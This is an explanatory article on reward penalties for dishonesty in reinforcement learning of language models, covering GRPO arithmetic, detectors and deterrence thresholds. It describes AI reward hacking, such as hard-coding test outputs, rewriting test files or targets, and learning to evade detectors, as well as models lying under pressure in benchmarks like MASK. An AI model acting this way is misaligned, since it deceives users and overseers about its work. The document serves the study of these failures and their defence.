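# Reward penalties for honesty and faithfulness in reinforcement learning

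## Reinforcement learning, added penalties and reward hacking

After a large language model has learned to produce text, developers use reinforcement learning to shape how it answers. A program gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If a false statement, a misleading account of the model's own work or an abandoned promise scores higher than the honest alternative, training makes the dishonest answer more likely. One remedy is to measure how far an answer departs from honesty, or from the documents it should be based on, with a second score and subtract a multiple of that score from the task reward.

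Researchers studying reward penalties for dishonesty need to work out what to penalise, how heavily to penalise it, and whether the penalty works. A penalised model may become more honest, or it may only learn to avoid triggering whatever is used to measure its dishonesty.

### The training loop

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this process in the field's standard terms. The model is a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Each new token is an action, and the situation in which the model acts is the prompt plus everything it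 has written so far.

Reinforcement learning uses the randomness in a model's output. The trainer has the model write several answers to a prompt and scores each one. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable. It repeats this cycle with new prompts and the updated model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with instruction fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the next token of example answers. Reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

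Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write the desired answer in advance. This is much of its appeal, but it also makes reward hacking possible, because training strengthens any behavior the model tries that scores well, whether it is a correct solution or a trick. A solution or trick that never appears among the model's samples receives no reward.

The scores come mainly from reward models or fixed rules. A reward model is a second network that developers train on human preferences to predict which answers people would like. A fixed rule might check a mathematical result or run a set of tests on a computer program. In the simplest arrangement, which Pan and colleagues call an outcome-level reward, the whole answer receives one number at the end, with no indication of which sentence or line of code accounts for it.

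### GRPO and the advantage

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the same score may be worth reinforcing on a hard question but not on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, compares each score with the reward predicted by an extra network, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the extra network and compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt.

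For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives them rewards r₁, r₂, and so on. The *advantage* of answer i is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. If it is positive, training makes the answer more likely; if negative, less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by moving the probabilities.

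Suppose the model writes eight programs for one programming problem. (The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 answers per question.) Two pass the tests and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing program about −0.58. If all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case.

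Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticise the division by the standard deviation. When nearly all answers to a question pass, or nearly all fail, the rewards barely vary, and dividing by a small number inflates the advantages, so very easy and very hard questions weigh more than the rest. Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO averages over the length of each answer, which spreads the negative signal more thinly over long wrong answers and so favours them over short ones. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. In the example the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs as before but different sizes. The difference in size can matter a good deal once a penalty enters the reward.

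### KL regularisation

Many training runs also include a charge for changing the model too much. The trainer keeps a frozen *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, and maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the trained model's probability for a text to the reference model's, taken over texts that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

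The usual reason for the KL penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. As training pushes the model towards unusual answers, the reward model becomes less accurate, and an answer can score well because of scoring errors. With PPO, the standard practice is to subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* instead put it directly into the training objective, which keeps the advantage calculation simple, and set its coefficient β to 0.04.

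Liu and colleagues set β to zero. They argue that a rule-based check does not become less accurate when the answers become unusual, so there is no longer a reason to stay close to the reference model. This is a fair argument about drift, but it is less reassuring when the rule had a gap from the beginning, as an incomplete set of tests does.

KL regularisation also cannot replace a penalty on dishonesty. It penalises any departure from the reference model, including a change towards honesty, but does not penalise a model for repeating a falsehood exactly as often as the reference model does.

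### Reward hacking

The reward in these schemes is always a stand-in for what developers want. They want a working program or a true and useful answer, but they can only compute a test result or a predicted preference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the measured reward a "proxy gap". They connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter formal definition, which applies only when pursuing the stand-in worsens performance on the true objective.

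Reward hacking is easiest to see in coding. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) a folder containing a problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests. The agent can read and change all of these files, so it can write the expected outputs into its program, have the program look up the answers in the test file, or rewrite the testing files so that everything passes. *EvilGenie* holds back a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

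An agent hard-codes when it copies the tests' expected outputs into its program. For example, if the problem is to find the length of the longest rising stretch in a list of numbers, the visible tests might be three lists whose answers are 4, 2 and 7. A real solution works through the list and counts. A hard-coded program checks whether its input is one of the three known lists and prints the matching answer, so it passes every visible test but can't solve a fourth list. Held-out tests would expose it, but if the reward depends only on the visible tests, the program earns the full reward of 1.

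Suppose that, in the group of eight, the two passing programs were both hard-coded and the six failures were honest attempts with bugs. The advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58 because the rewards have not changed, so the next update makes hard-coding more likely and honest attempts less likely. Automatic tests check only a narrow part of what the developer wanted, as Wang and colleagues observe, though they can look safer than a learned reward model because they don't depend on anyone's taste.

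Hard-coding is primarily a shortcut. It becomes dishonest when the agent presents the program as a general solution. If the agent included a note admitting that the program only prints stored answers, nobody would be misled. Experiments that penalise hard-coding are therefore directly relevant to honesty only if they also examine what the agent claimed. Otherwise, they are relevant by analogy.

### Subtracting a penalty

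The basic form of the remedy is

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty term

The task reward is the score for doing the job. The penalty term, usually between 0 and 1, measures the departure from honesty or faithfulness, and the penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much that departure lowers the total reward. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to coding agents. The task reward is 1 when the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the penalty term is an automatic monitor's score for shortcut behaviour.

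With λ = 0.5, a hard-coded program that passes the tests and receives the full penalty earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still more than the 0 earned by an honest program that fails. An honest program that passes earns 1, but the group may not contain one if the model can rarely solve the problem. With λ = 1.5, the hard-coded program earns −0.5, which is less than the honest failure earns.

In the original version of GRPO, the lighter penalty of λ = 0.5 has no effect on the advantages in the group of two detected cheats and six honest failures. The cheats now score 0.5 and the mean falls to 0.125, but the standard deviation also halves, to about 0.22, so the advantages stay at +1.73 for the cheats and −0.58 for the honest failures. In Dr. GRPO, the same penalty cuts the cheats' advantage from +0.75 to +0.375, though training would still push towards cheating. At λ = 1.5 the signs reverse under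 both versions, and in the original the cheats get −1.73 and the honest failures +0.58.

An honest success in the group does not by itself stop training from reinforcing the cheats. If an honest program that passes replaces one of the six failures and λ stays at 0.5, the mean reward is 0.25. The cheats score 0.5, so training still reinforces them, though less strongly than it reinforces the honest success. At λ = 1.5, the cheats score −0.5, which is below the mean of 0.

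Jiang and colleagues note that in their set-up, a detected shortcut can still earn more reward than an honest failure at any penalty weight λ up to 1. At exactly 1, a full penalty would produce a tie, but a monitor that gives graded scores will often give less than the maximum, and a score of 0.9 leaves the shortcut 0.1 ahead of an unpenalized failure. The threshold of 1 assumes a task reward that runs from 0 to 1. If passing earned a reward of 100, λ = 1.5 would be negligible. In general, the weight needed also depends on how often dishonesty goes undetected, which requires a separate derivation.

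### Detectors and their errors

All of this assumes a *detector* that can tell cheats from honest attempts. The detector may be another language model that judges the output, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states while the model writes or rereads text. Jiang and colleagues' main monitor is a probe that uses states the coding agent computes anyway as it generates its program.

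A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of dishonest outputs that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of honest outputs that it flags. A detector that produces a graded score needs a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off to catch more dishonest outputs generally means flagging more honest ones too. Some training schemes instead multiply λ by the score itself, so honest outputs with middling scores each receive a small penalty.

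The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common dishonesty is. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are dishonest, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 of the dishonest outputs and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so a third of its flags are wrong.

The cost of each error shows up in the total reward. With the same coding task, and a penalty term of 1 for anything the detector flags:

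| Output | Task reward | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success, not flagged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest success, flagged by mistake | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Honest failure, not flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest failure, flagged by mistake | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Passing cheat, flagged | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Passing cheat, missed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the detector always misses a kind of cheat, that cheat gets the same reward as honest success whatever the penalty weight λ, so raising λ has no effect on it. Raising λ does increase the penalty for honest programs that are flagged by mistake. At λ = 1.5, a correct, honest program that is wrongly flagged scores lower than an honest program that does not work.

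The two rates also change during training. Developers usually measure them on outputs the model produced before the penalty was added, and training then changes the outputs. Because the total reward favours outputs that avoid being flagged, the true positive rate can fall while the dishonesty continues, which is known as evasion.

Both rates depend on which outputs count as dishonest. Jiang and colleagues discuss a coding agent that removes a test its program cannot pass instead of fixing the bug. The exploit succeeds if the program passes every remaining test and fails otherwise. A detector trained on labels that mark only successful exploits learns to classify failed attempts as honest. Jiang and colleagues argue that the labels should mark the behaviour whether or not it succeeds. Under their definition, a detector that misses failed attempts has a lower true positive rate than it would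 if only successful exploits counted as dishonest.

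## What counts as dishonest or unfaithful

A detector scores an output for dishonesty by comparing it with one of five things, and the same sentence often scores differently depending on which one trainers choose. *Truthfulness* is agreement between what the model says and the facts. *Honesty* is agreement between what it says and what it believes, as far as anyone can measure belief. *Source faithfulness* is agreement with the documents or evidence in the prompt, and *reasoning faithfulness* is agreement between the written reasoning and what actually produced the answer. The fifth comparison is with a *stated position*, a claim, promise or stance that the speaker, or the person it speaks for, has already put on record.

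### Facts, beliefs and impressions

Truthfulness is the simplest criterion to score. The trainer gathers questions with known answers, compares the model's answers with the reference answers, and sets the penalty term to 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. If a reference answer is out of date, this method penalizes a model for giving the correct, current answer.

Judging whether a model is honest requires an estimate of what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Because researchers still dispute whether language models believe anything in the human sense, the paper defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are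 consistent. An honesty penalty would be 1 when the model's statement contradicts that answer.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) test whether a model believes its own claims by questioning it afterwards. They train models to persuade a listener, pick out claims that the evidence does not support, and ask the same model whether each claim is accurate, once outside the conversation and once in the middle of it. They class a claim as deception if the model rejects it and as an honest error if the model accepts it, and they find both.

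A method that takes less work is to have a judge model rate the output. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a penalty in which a language model rates the severity of undesirable behaviour, including deception, and training lowers the reward accordingly. A judge that sees only the text has to infer what the model that wrote it believed.

None of these methods reliably catches a true statement that misleads. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, grades sellers' honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie about the seller's lowest acceptable price scores 0, a misleading claim that is not technically a lie scores 1, and withholding unhelpful information scores 2. The boundary between the bottom two grades is blurry. In one trial, a buyer offered $1.50 for goods that the seller would have sold for $1.32, and the seller said the offer "barely covers the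 flour and time". The judge gave that seller 0. A trainer who converted the scale into a penalty by subtracting a quarter of the grade from 1 would give misleading claims a penalty of 0.75 and withholding information a penalty of 0.5, but may not want to penalize withholding.

Another approach, used by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, is to track how far a house buyer's beliefs are from the facts as a seller talks. In one conversation, the seller admitted that the house had no garage and no basement. The distance started at 2, stayed there, then fell to 1 and 0. The average change was −0.667, so the buyer ended up better informed. A true but misleading statement would increase the distance, but so would an inattentive buyer's misunderstanding of an honest seller. A penalty based on this measure would therefore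 penalize the seller for the buyer's mistake.

### Documents and written reasoning

An *entailment check* can measure faithfulness to a source. A judge model splits the output into claims and decides whether the source supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each one. The trainer must choose whether to count unmentioned claims against the model. Wei and colleagues do, and they call a claim with no basis in the evidence a fabrication. They distinguish this from misrepresentation, which distorts something in the evidence.

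The penalty term can be the share of claims that lack support, so an answer with one unsupported claim out of five scores 0.2. The model can halve that score by padding the answer with five supported claims. Counting unsupported claims instead removes this loophole but penalizes long answers more, because they have more chances for mistakes.

Reasoning faithfulness can't be checked against a document or reference answer, so the tester has to change the prompt or the reasoning and see how this affects the answer. In a hint test, the tester asks a question without and then with a misleading hint in the prompt, and keeps the cases where the answer changes to match the hint. If the written reasoning in one of these cases doesn't acknowledge the hint, it has left out what changed the answer, and the penalty term is 1.

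Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that doesn't need a new trap for every task. They ask for reasoning that is sufficient (the answer is predictable from the reasoning), complete (the prompt adds nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known) and necessary (altering the reasoning alters the answer). To test sufficiency, they have a separate model read the reasoning C and compute H(A | C), its remaining uncertainty about the answer A. They test completeness by blocking the answer's access to the prompt, and necessity by blocking its access to the reasoning. In both cases they measure the change in the answer probabilities with the KL divergence. A second version uses gradients to measure how much of the answer's sensitivity is to the prompt tokens and how much is to the reasoning tokens.

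These measures don't always agree. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the measure that blocks access to the reasoning ranked it as less faithful. Blocking access to the prompt gave distorted results when a model was almost certain of its answer. Comparing two models gives only weak evidence for choosing between measures, but a penalty based on the one that reversed the ranking could train models to write less faithful reasoning.

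Reasoning can be faithful even when the answer is a lie. If a seller writes in their notes, "the buyer will leave if I mention the damp", and then denies there is any damp, the notes are faithful because they give the real reason for the denial.

### Stated positions

A statement can be checked against a position stated earlier by the speaker or by someone the speaker represents. The usual tool would be a contradiction classifier, a model that estimates the probability that two statements conflict. That probability can serve directly as the penalty term.

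A speaker's past statements include claims and promises, which call for different treatment. A speaker should withdraw a claim when the evidence turns against it, but keep a promise even when doing so becomes inconvenient. In MASK's "doubling down" tests, the model has already produced a falsehood and the prompt presses it to confirm what it said. A penalty for contradicting its earlier statement would push the model towards repeating the falsehood.

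An assigned position comes from outside the model. Suppose a campaign assistant answers voters' questions for a candidate whose platform opposes a new bypass. The classifier compares each answer with the platform, not with the assistant's own belief about the bypass. The assistant can honestly say "the candidate opposes the bypass." But if it adds that the bypass would double local traffic, knowing that the forecasts don't show this, it is lying, even if the claim fits the platform.

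### A seller describing a house

Suppose a language model sells a house for its owner, working from a brochure, a surveyor's report and the owner's instructions. In the table, the honesty penalty compares what the model says with what it believes, as Ren and colleagues do, and the source penalty applies to any claim about the house that the documents contradict or don't mention. In every row except the last, the model's written reasoning actually produced what it said.

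| What the seller does | Truthfulness | Honesty | Source | Reasoning | Own position | Assigned position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the roof is 10 years old and believes it; the roof is 30 years old and the documents don't mention its age | Fires | – | Fires | – | – | – |
| Says, as the brochure does, that the basement "has been dry all year", knowing that it flooded in the three years before | – | – | – | – | – | – |
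| Repeats the brochure's wrong floor area, believing it | Fires | – | – | – | – | – |
| Repeats the wrong floor area, knowing that it is wrong | Fires | Fires | – | – | – | – |
| Promises to hold the house until Friday, then announces on Wednesday that it won't | – | – | – | – | Fires | – |
| Says the boiler works, then withdraws the claim after reading the surveyor's report | – | – | – | – | Fires | – |
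| Admits, as the surveyor's report does, that lorries pass at night, although the owner told it to call the street quiet | – | – | – | – | – | Fires |
| Suggests a price and cites nearby sales, although a figure in the owner's note decided it | – | – | – | Fires | – | – |

The claim about the dry basement would pass the test in every column. Catching it would require either measuring what the buyer comes to believe or using a judge with a category for misleading claims.

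The targets differ most clearly on the floor area. A source penalty does not apply when the seller repeats the brochure's figure, even if the seller knows it is wrong. It does apply if the seller gives the correct area, because that contradicts the brochure. The seller can avoid both penalties by attributing the figure, as in "the brochure gives 140 square metres, but I believe it is 120". This works only if the entailment check treats the second half as a correction, which a crude check may not do.

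The broken promise and the new view of the boiler produce identical rows, although most people would blame the seller only for the first. To tell them apart, the judge needs to know whether the earlier statement was a promise and whether new evidence arrived before the change. If the seller never meant to hold the house, it lied on Monday when it made the promise, and an honesty check would have to examine its plans at that point. If it sells the house on Wednesday without saying anything, the classifier has no second statement to evaluate.

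### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK distinguishes the two floor-area rows by recording the model's belief separately from its statement. Each of the 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A human-written *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to state something else, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. Neutral questions then elicit the model's belief.

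Ren and colleagues ask the model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. A judge model then reduces the belief B and the pressured statement S to plain values, and a program compares them to measure honesty. Comparing B with the true answer measures accuracy. Suppose the true rate is 11.4% and the model writes 4% in the press statement. The model is honest but inaccurate if it believes the rate was 4%, and accurate but lying if it believes 11.4%.

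MASK's automatic labels matched those Ren and colleagues assigned by hand 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples. They also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statements had been true, and its admissions matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of cases. MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. The prompt writers built intent to mislead into the scenarios, and the program doesn't check for it in each response.

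None of the models in the main 2025 comparison gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of examples. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Scores have risen much higher since then. Scale AI, the data company that built MASK with the Center for AI Safety, ranks models by the share of 500 private examples on which they do not lie. The best score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard had reached 96.1% by September 2025, and the best on the newer edition, Scale Labs' *MASK*, is 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking ties for first place at 95.3%, while Mistral Medium 3 scores 42.6%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's own results, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

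These percentages make the weaker models look more honest than they are. Non-committal responses and cases of no belief count towards the honesty score, and Scale Labs puts them at roughly 25–35% of responses. A model with a score of 60% and a non-committal share of 30% is explicitly honest 30% of the time and lies 40% of the time. The distortion is smaller for the top models, since a model that scores 96% lies in only 4% of cases, however often it is non-committal. High scores may also be partly due to the test's age, because the prompt writers designed the prompts to pressure models from 2024. If a trainer penalized lies as MASK defines them, a model could reduce the penalty by committing itself less often.

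Part of the disagreement about MASK concerns models that are assigned a position to take. In 27% of the private examples, the system prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. These examples have no separate belief question, because MASK treats the supplied facts as what the model knows. MASK therefore measures something close to source faithfulness in these examples, and it counts following the instruction as lying.

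xAI has changed how it counts such cases. On a modified MASK, it reported dishonesty rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20, and suggested that better instruction-following might explain the fall, so the figures are weak evidence for its training penalty. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. On that version Grok 4.5 scores 0.67% and Grok 4.6 scores 1.90%. Some such correction is reasonable, since an actor isn't lying. But a press officer is also playing a role, and the public still acts on what the press officer says. The two versions count different things, so nobody can read the drop from 27% to under 2% as a gain in honesty.

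### Whether penalising false statements trains honesty

Penalizing false statements is easier than penalizing lies, because reference answers are much easier to collect than a model's beliefs. The two penalties are equivalent if the model's beliefs are always correct, since a statement is then false exactly when it contradicts a belief. The more often the model's beliefs are wrong, the weaker the case that penalizing false statements will make it more honest.

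Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, has the wrong belief about 20% of them, and lies 10% of the time whether or not its belief is correct.

| Belief | Model states its belief | Model contradicts its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (800) | 720 honest and true | 80 lies, all false |
| Wrong (200) | 180 honest errors | 20 lies that happen to be true |

The penalty fires on 260 statements, and only 80 of them, or 31%, are lies. As a detector of dishonesty, the truthfulness check has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. If the model were wrong about only 2% of the questions, the same calculation would give 98% and 2%, and 84% of the flagged statements would be lies. So the shortcut is a fair one on questions that the model nearly always gets right, and a poor one on hard questions. (With numerical answers a lie rarely hits the truth by luck, so the 20 accidental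 truths mostly disappear, but the honest errors remain.)

A model penalized for an honest error can avoid the penalty in future by learning the fact, or by declining to answer if the scoring allows it. It can also learn to give whatever answer it expects the grader to reward, and where that differs from its belief, the penalty has trained it to lie. When the model's belief matches the reference answer, stating its belief and stating the answer it expects the grader to reward earn the same reward, so it's impossible to tell from those questions alone which one the model has learned to do.

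Ren and colleagues offer some evidence against the assumption that a model which knows more will also lie less. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60). The comparison doesn't test a penalty, and models from different developers differ in much besides size.

Defenders of using a truthfulness penalty as a shortcut reply that nobody can observe belief. An elicited belief is another model output, and it can change with the setting. The models in Wei and colleagues' study accepted more of their own fabrications as true when questioned mid-conversation than when questioned outside it. If the penalty compares two of the model's outputs during training, the model can also escape it by changing its neutral answer to match the lie, but it can't change a reference answer. And a model that invents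 a figure on a subject where it has no stable belief isn't lying under MASK's definition, though a truthfulness penalty would still apply.

The reply gives good reasons to penalise false statements as well, but honest errors still aren't lies. A trainer can narrow the gap between false statements and lies by asking the model neutral questions before training and treating the penalty as an honesty penalty only on questions the model answers consistently and correctly. A false answer to one of those questions under pressure is probably a lie, and the stored answers can't change during training. These questions exclude everything the model is wrong or unsure about, so they can't be used to test whether it will report a mistaken belief honestly.

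## How large a penalty must be to make honesty pay

Honest answers earn more than lies when the penalty for lying, multiplied by the chance of catching the lie, exceeds the extra reward from lying. The smallest penalty weight λ that meets this condition is therefore larger when lies are harder to detect, just as a parking fine must be larger to deter drivers if wardens rarely come round.

### The deterrence inequality

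The argument has four premises:

1. On a given prompt, a lie earns g more task reward than an honest answer.
2. The detector flags a lie with probability q and an honest answer with probability f, and each flag subtracts λ from the reward.
3. The values of g, q and f stay the same throughout training.
4. Training makes whichever kind of answer has the higher average total reward more common.

If an honest answer earns a task reward of R, its average total is R − λf. The lie's average total is R + g − λq. The honest answer comes out ahead when λ(q − f) is greater than g, which for q greater than f means

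λ > g / (q − f)

Suppose g = 1, as when a lie turns a failure worth 0 into a pass worth 1. The table gives the value that λ must exceed.

| Share of lies flagged (q) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 0.6 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| 0.3 | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 20.00 |

If q is equal to or less than f, no penalty weight is large enough to give honesty the higher average reward. When they are equal, the penalty lowers both averages by the same amount, so lying stays ahead by g. When q is less than f, raising λ increases lying's advantage.

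A weight can satisfy the inequality and still be too large. At λ = 20 and f = 0.05, false flags subtract an average of 1 point from honest answers, which is the whole reward for passing. An honest answer then earns no more on average than an empty reply that the detector never flags.

Economists use the same reasoning about fines. The legal reference site FindLaw gives the optimal fine as the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula it traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If an offense does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection, the fine should be $4,000. Offenders then pay for the harm they do, on average, but someone who gains more than $1,000 will still offend. To deter all lying, a trainer has to use the liar's gain instead of the harm. The legal counterpart of f is the chance of convicting an innocent person. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the standard result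 that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, because both errors reduce the difference in expected punishment between the guilty and the innocent.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference between two rates in a mathematical model of GRPO. The checker in this model sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes fails to reward right ones. Wrong answers disappear over training if the checker rewards them less often than right ones, and take over if it rewards them more often. The size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a small language model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. Any positive difference is enough in the mathematical model because the reward depends only on the checker's verdict. When lying also earns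 g, the difference has to exceed g/λ.

### When the model is unsure

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain, and a penalty on wrong answers affects which of these pays. Let a right answer earn 1, abstaining earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −λ. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

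c > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) credits the rule to Chow (1970), who studied the trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs in pattern recognition.

The condition for abstaining is the deterrence inequality in another form. A guess that is correct with probability c gains c on average, and the answer key flags it with probability 1 − c. Abstaining is never flagged, so it earns more than guessing on average when the penalty λ exceeds c/(1 − c).

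Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the rule to language models. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets λ to 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. (They print a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident should answer if t is 0.75 and abstain if t is 0.9, so if the question doesn't state the threshold, no single model can do best at every setting unless it is always right.

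The c in the rule is the model's actual chance of being right, which may differ from how confident it sounds. Suppose a model claims to be 90% sure of a group of answers but gets 60% of them right. At λ = 3 it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, so training corrects its overconfidence by pushing it to abstain on those questions.

A large penalty can also make a model say "I don't know" to questions it could answer. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones has to treat all questions alike. Bottman and Oblomkov's model got 70.1% of its answers to school mathematics problems right before training. At that accuracy, such a model gets more reward by abstaining on everything than by answering everything once the penalty λ exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this collapse as a false claim of ignorance.

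When a grader passes some wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering falls. If it passes 20% of wrong answers, an answer with probability c of being right is marked right with probability 0.2 + 0.8c. At λ = 3, answering then increases expected reward when confidence is above about 0.69, instead of 0.75.

### A search for the smallest penalty

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, searched for the smallest penalty that produces truthful reports. They used PPO to train small neural networks, rather than language models, to bid for simulated households trading solar power. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units.

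The auction is based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, which set each trader's payment according to how its presence affects everyone else. Under these rules a trader does best by reporting its true valuation, provided that the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total value. Cheap hardware may only manage an approximation that achieves a share α of that value, and this leaves room to profit from a false report. Shao and colleagues show that the profit is at most (1 − α)C, where C is the most that any one trader can change the total. If the operator detects a false report with probability ρ, truthful reporting is the best strategy whenever

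penalty > (1 − α)C / ρ

This is the deterrence inequality with (1 − α)C as the gain, ρ as q and no term for false flags. With C = 10, α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, for example, any penalty above 4 is enough. Since (1 − α)C is an upper limit on the gain, a smaller penalty may also work.

Shao and colleagues searched for the smallest effective penalty by testing widely spaced values and then narrowing the range by binary search, pausing learning while they measured how truthful the agents were. The smallest effective penalty was almost exactly proportional to the allocation error, 1 − α. With a fixed penalty, more than 90% of reports were truthful when α was 0.8 or higher, while agents consistently misreported when it was 0.6 or lower. The change came at around 0.7, where results varied a good deal between runs.

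This is good evidence that learning agents respond to the size of the gain as the formula predicts. The evidence on detection is weaker because the reported results vary α, the penalty and the tolerance for small discrepancies, but not ρ, so only theory supports dividing by ρ. The simulator also has access to each household's true valuation, and an agent can disguise a false bid only by keeping it within the tolerance, whereas a language model can word the same lie in many ways.

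### When the gain varies between prompts

The inequality uses a single gain g, but in practice the gain depends on the prompt. If a lie always passes, g is 1 minus the model's chance of passing honestly, so it is 0.1 on a problem the model solves honestly 90% of the time and 0.95 on one it solves 5% of the time. At q = 0.9 and f = 0.01, λ must exceed about 0.11 on the easy problem and 1.07 on the hard one. If a trainer sets λ to about 0.6, based on the average gain, lying still has a higher expected reward than honesty on the hard problem, where an honest model would usually have to admit failure.

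GRPO widens the difference. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in a group of 16 answers, an undetected hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass and 0.25 if it is one of 15 that pass.

Their experiments test the deterrence arithmetic on language models that hack coding tasks, so they bear on honesty only by analogy. In one task, the model must reach a target number using given numbers, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own file. A hack earns 1 more than an ordinary failure. A reliable second check audits 28% of the passing answers, and in the basic design a caught hack loses 2. The average loss is therefore 0.56, less than the gain of 1, so the inequality predicts that hacking will survive. In the one run that audited groups of answers at random, about half of the answers were hacks by the end.

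Li and colleagues also tried dividing the penalty by the audit probability, as Bentham's formula recommends. A caught hack then lost about 7.1 in reward, which averages to 2 across all hacks, caught or not. Hacking fell below 1% in all three runs. Those runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the two results differ in more than the size of the penalty. In a single run with GRPO's division restored, 19% of answers were still hacks at the end.

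The division limits how negative an advantage can be. In a group of eight, the lowest possible value is about −2.47, however large the penalty. A huge penalty on one caught hack also lowers the group's mean, which gives every other answer a positive advantage, including any hacks that the audit missed. This breaks the premise that training follows the average total reward, so under the original GRPO the inequality is only a rough guide when penalties are large and rare.

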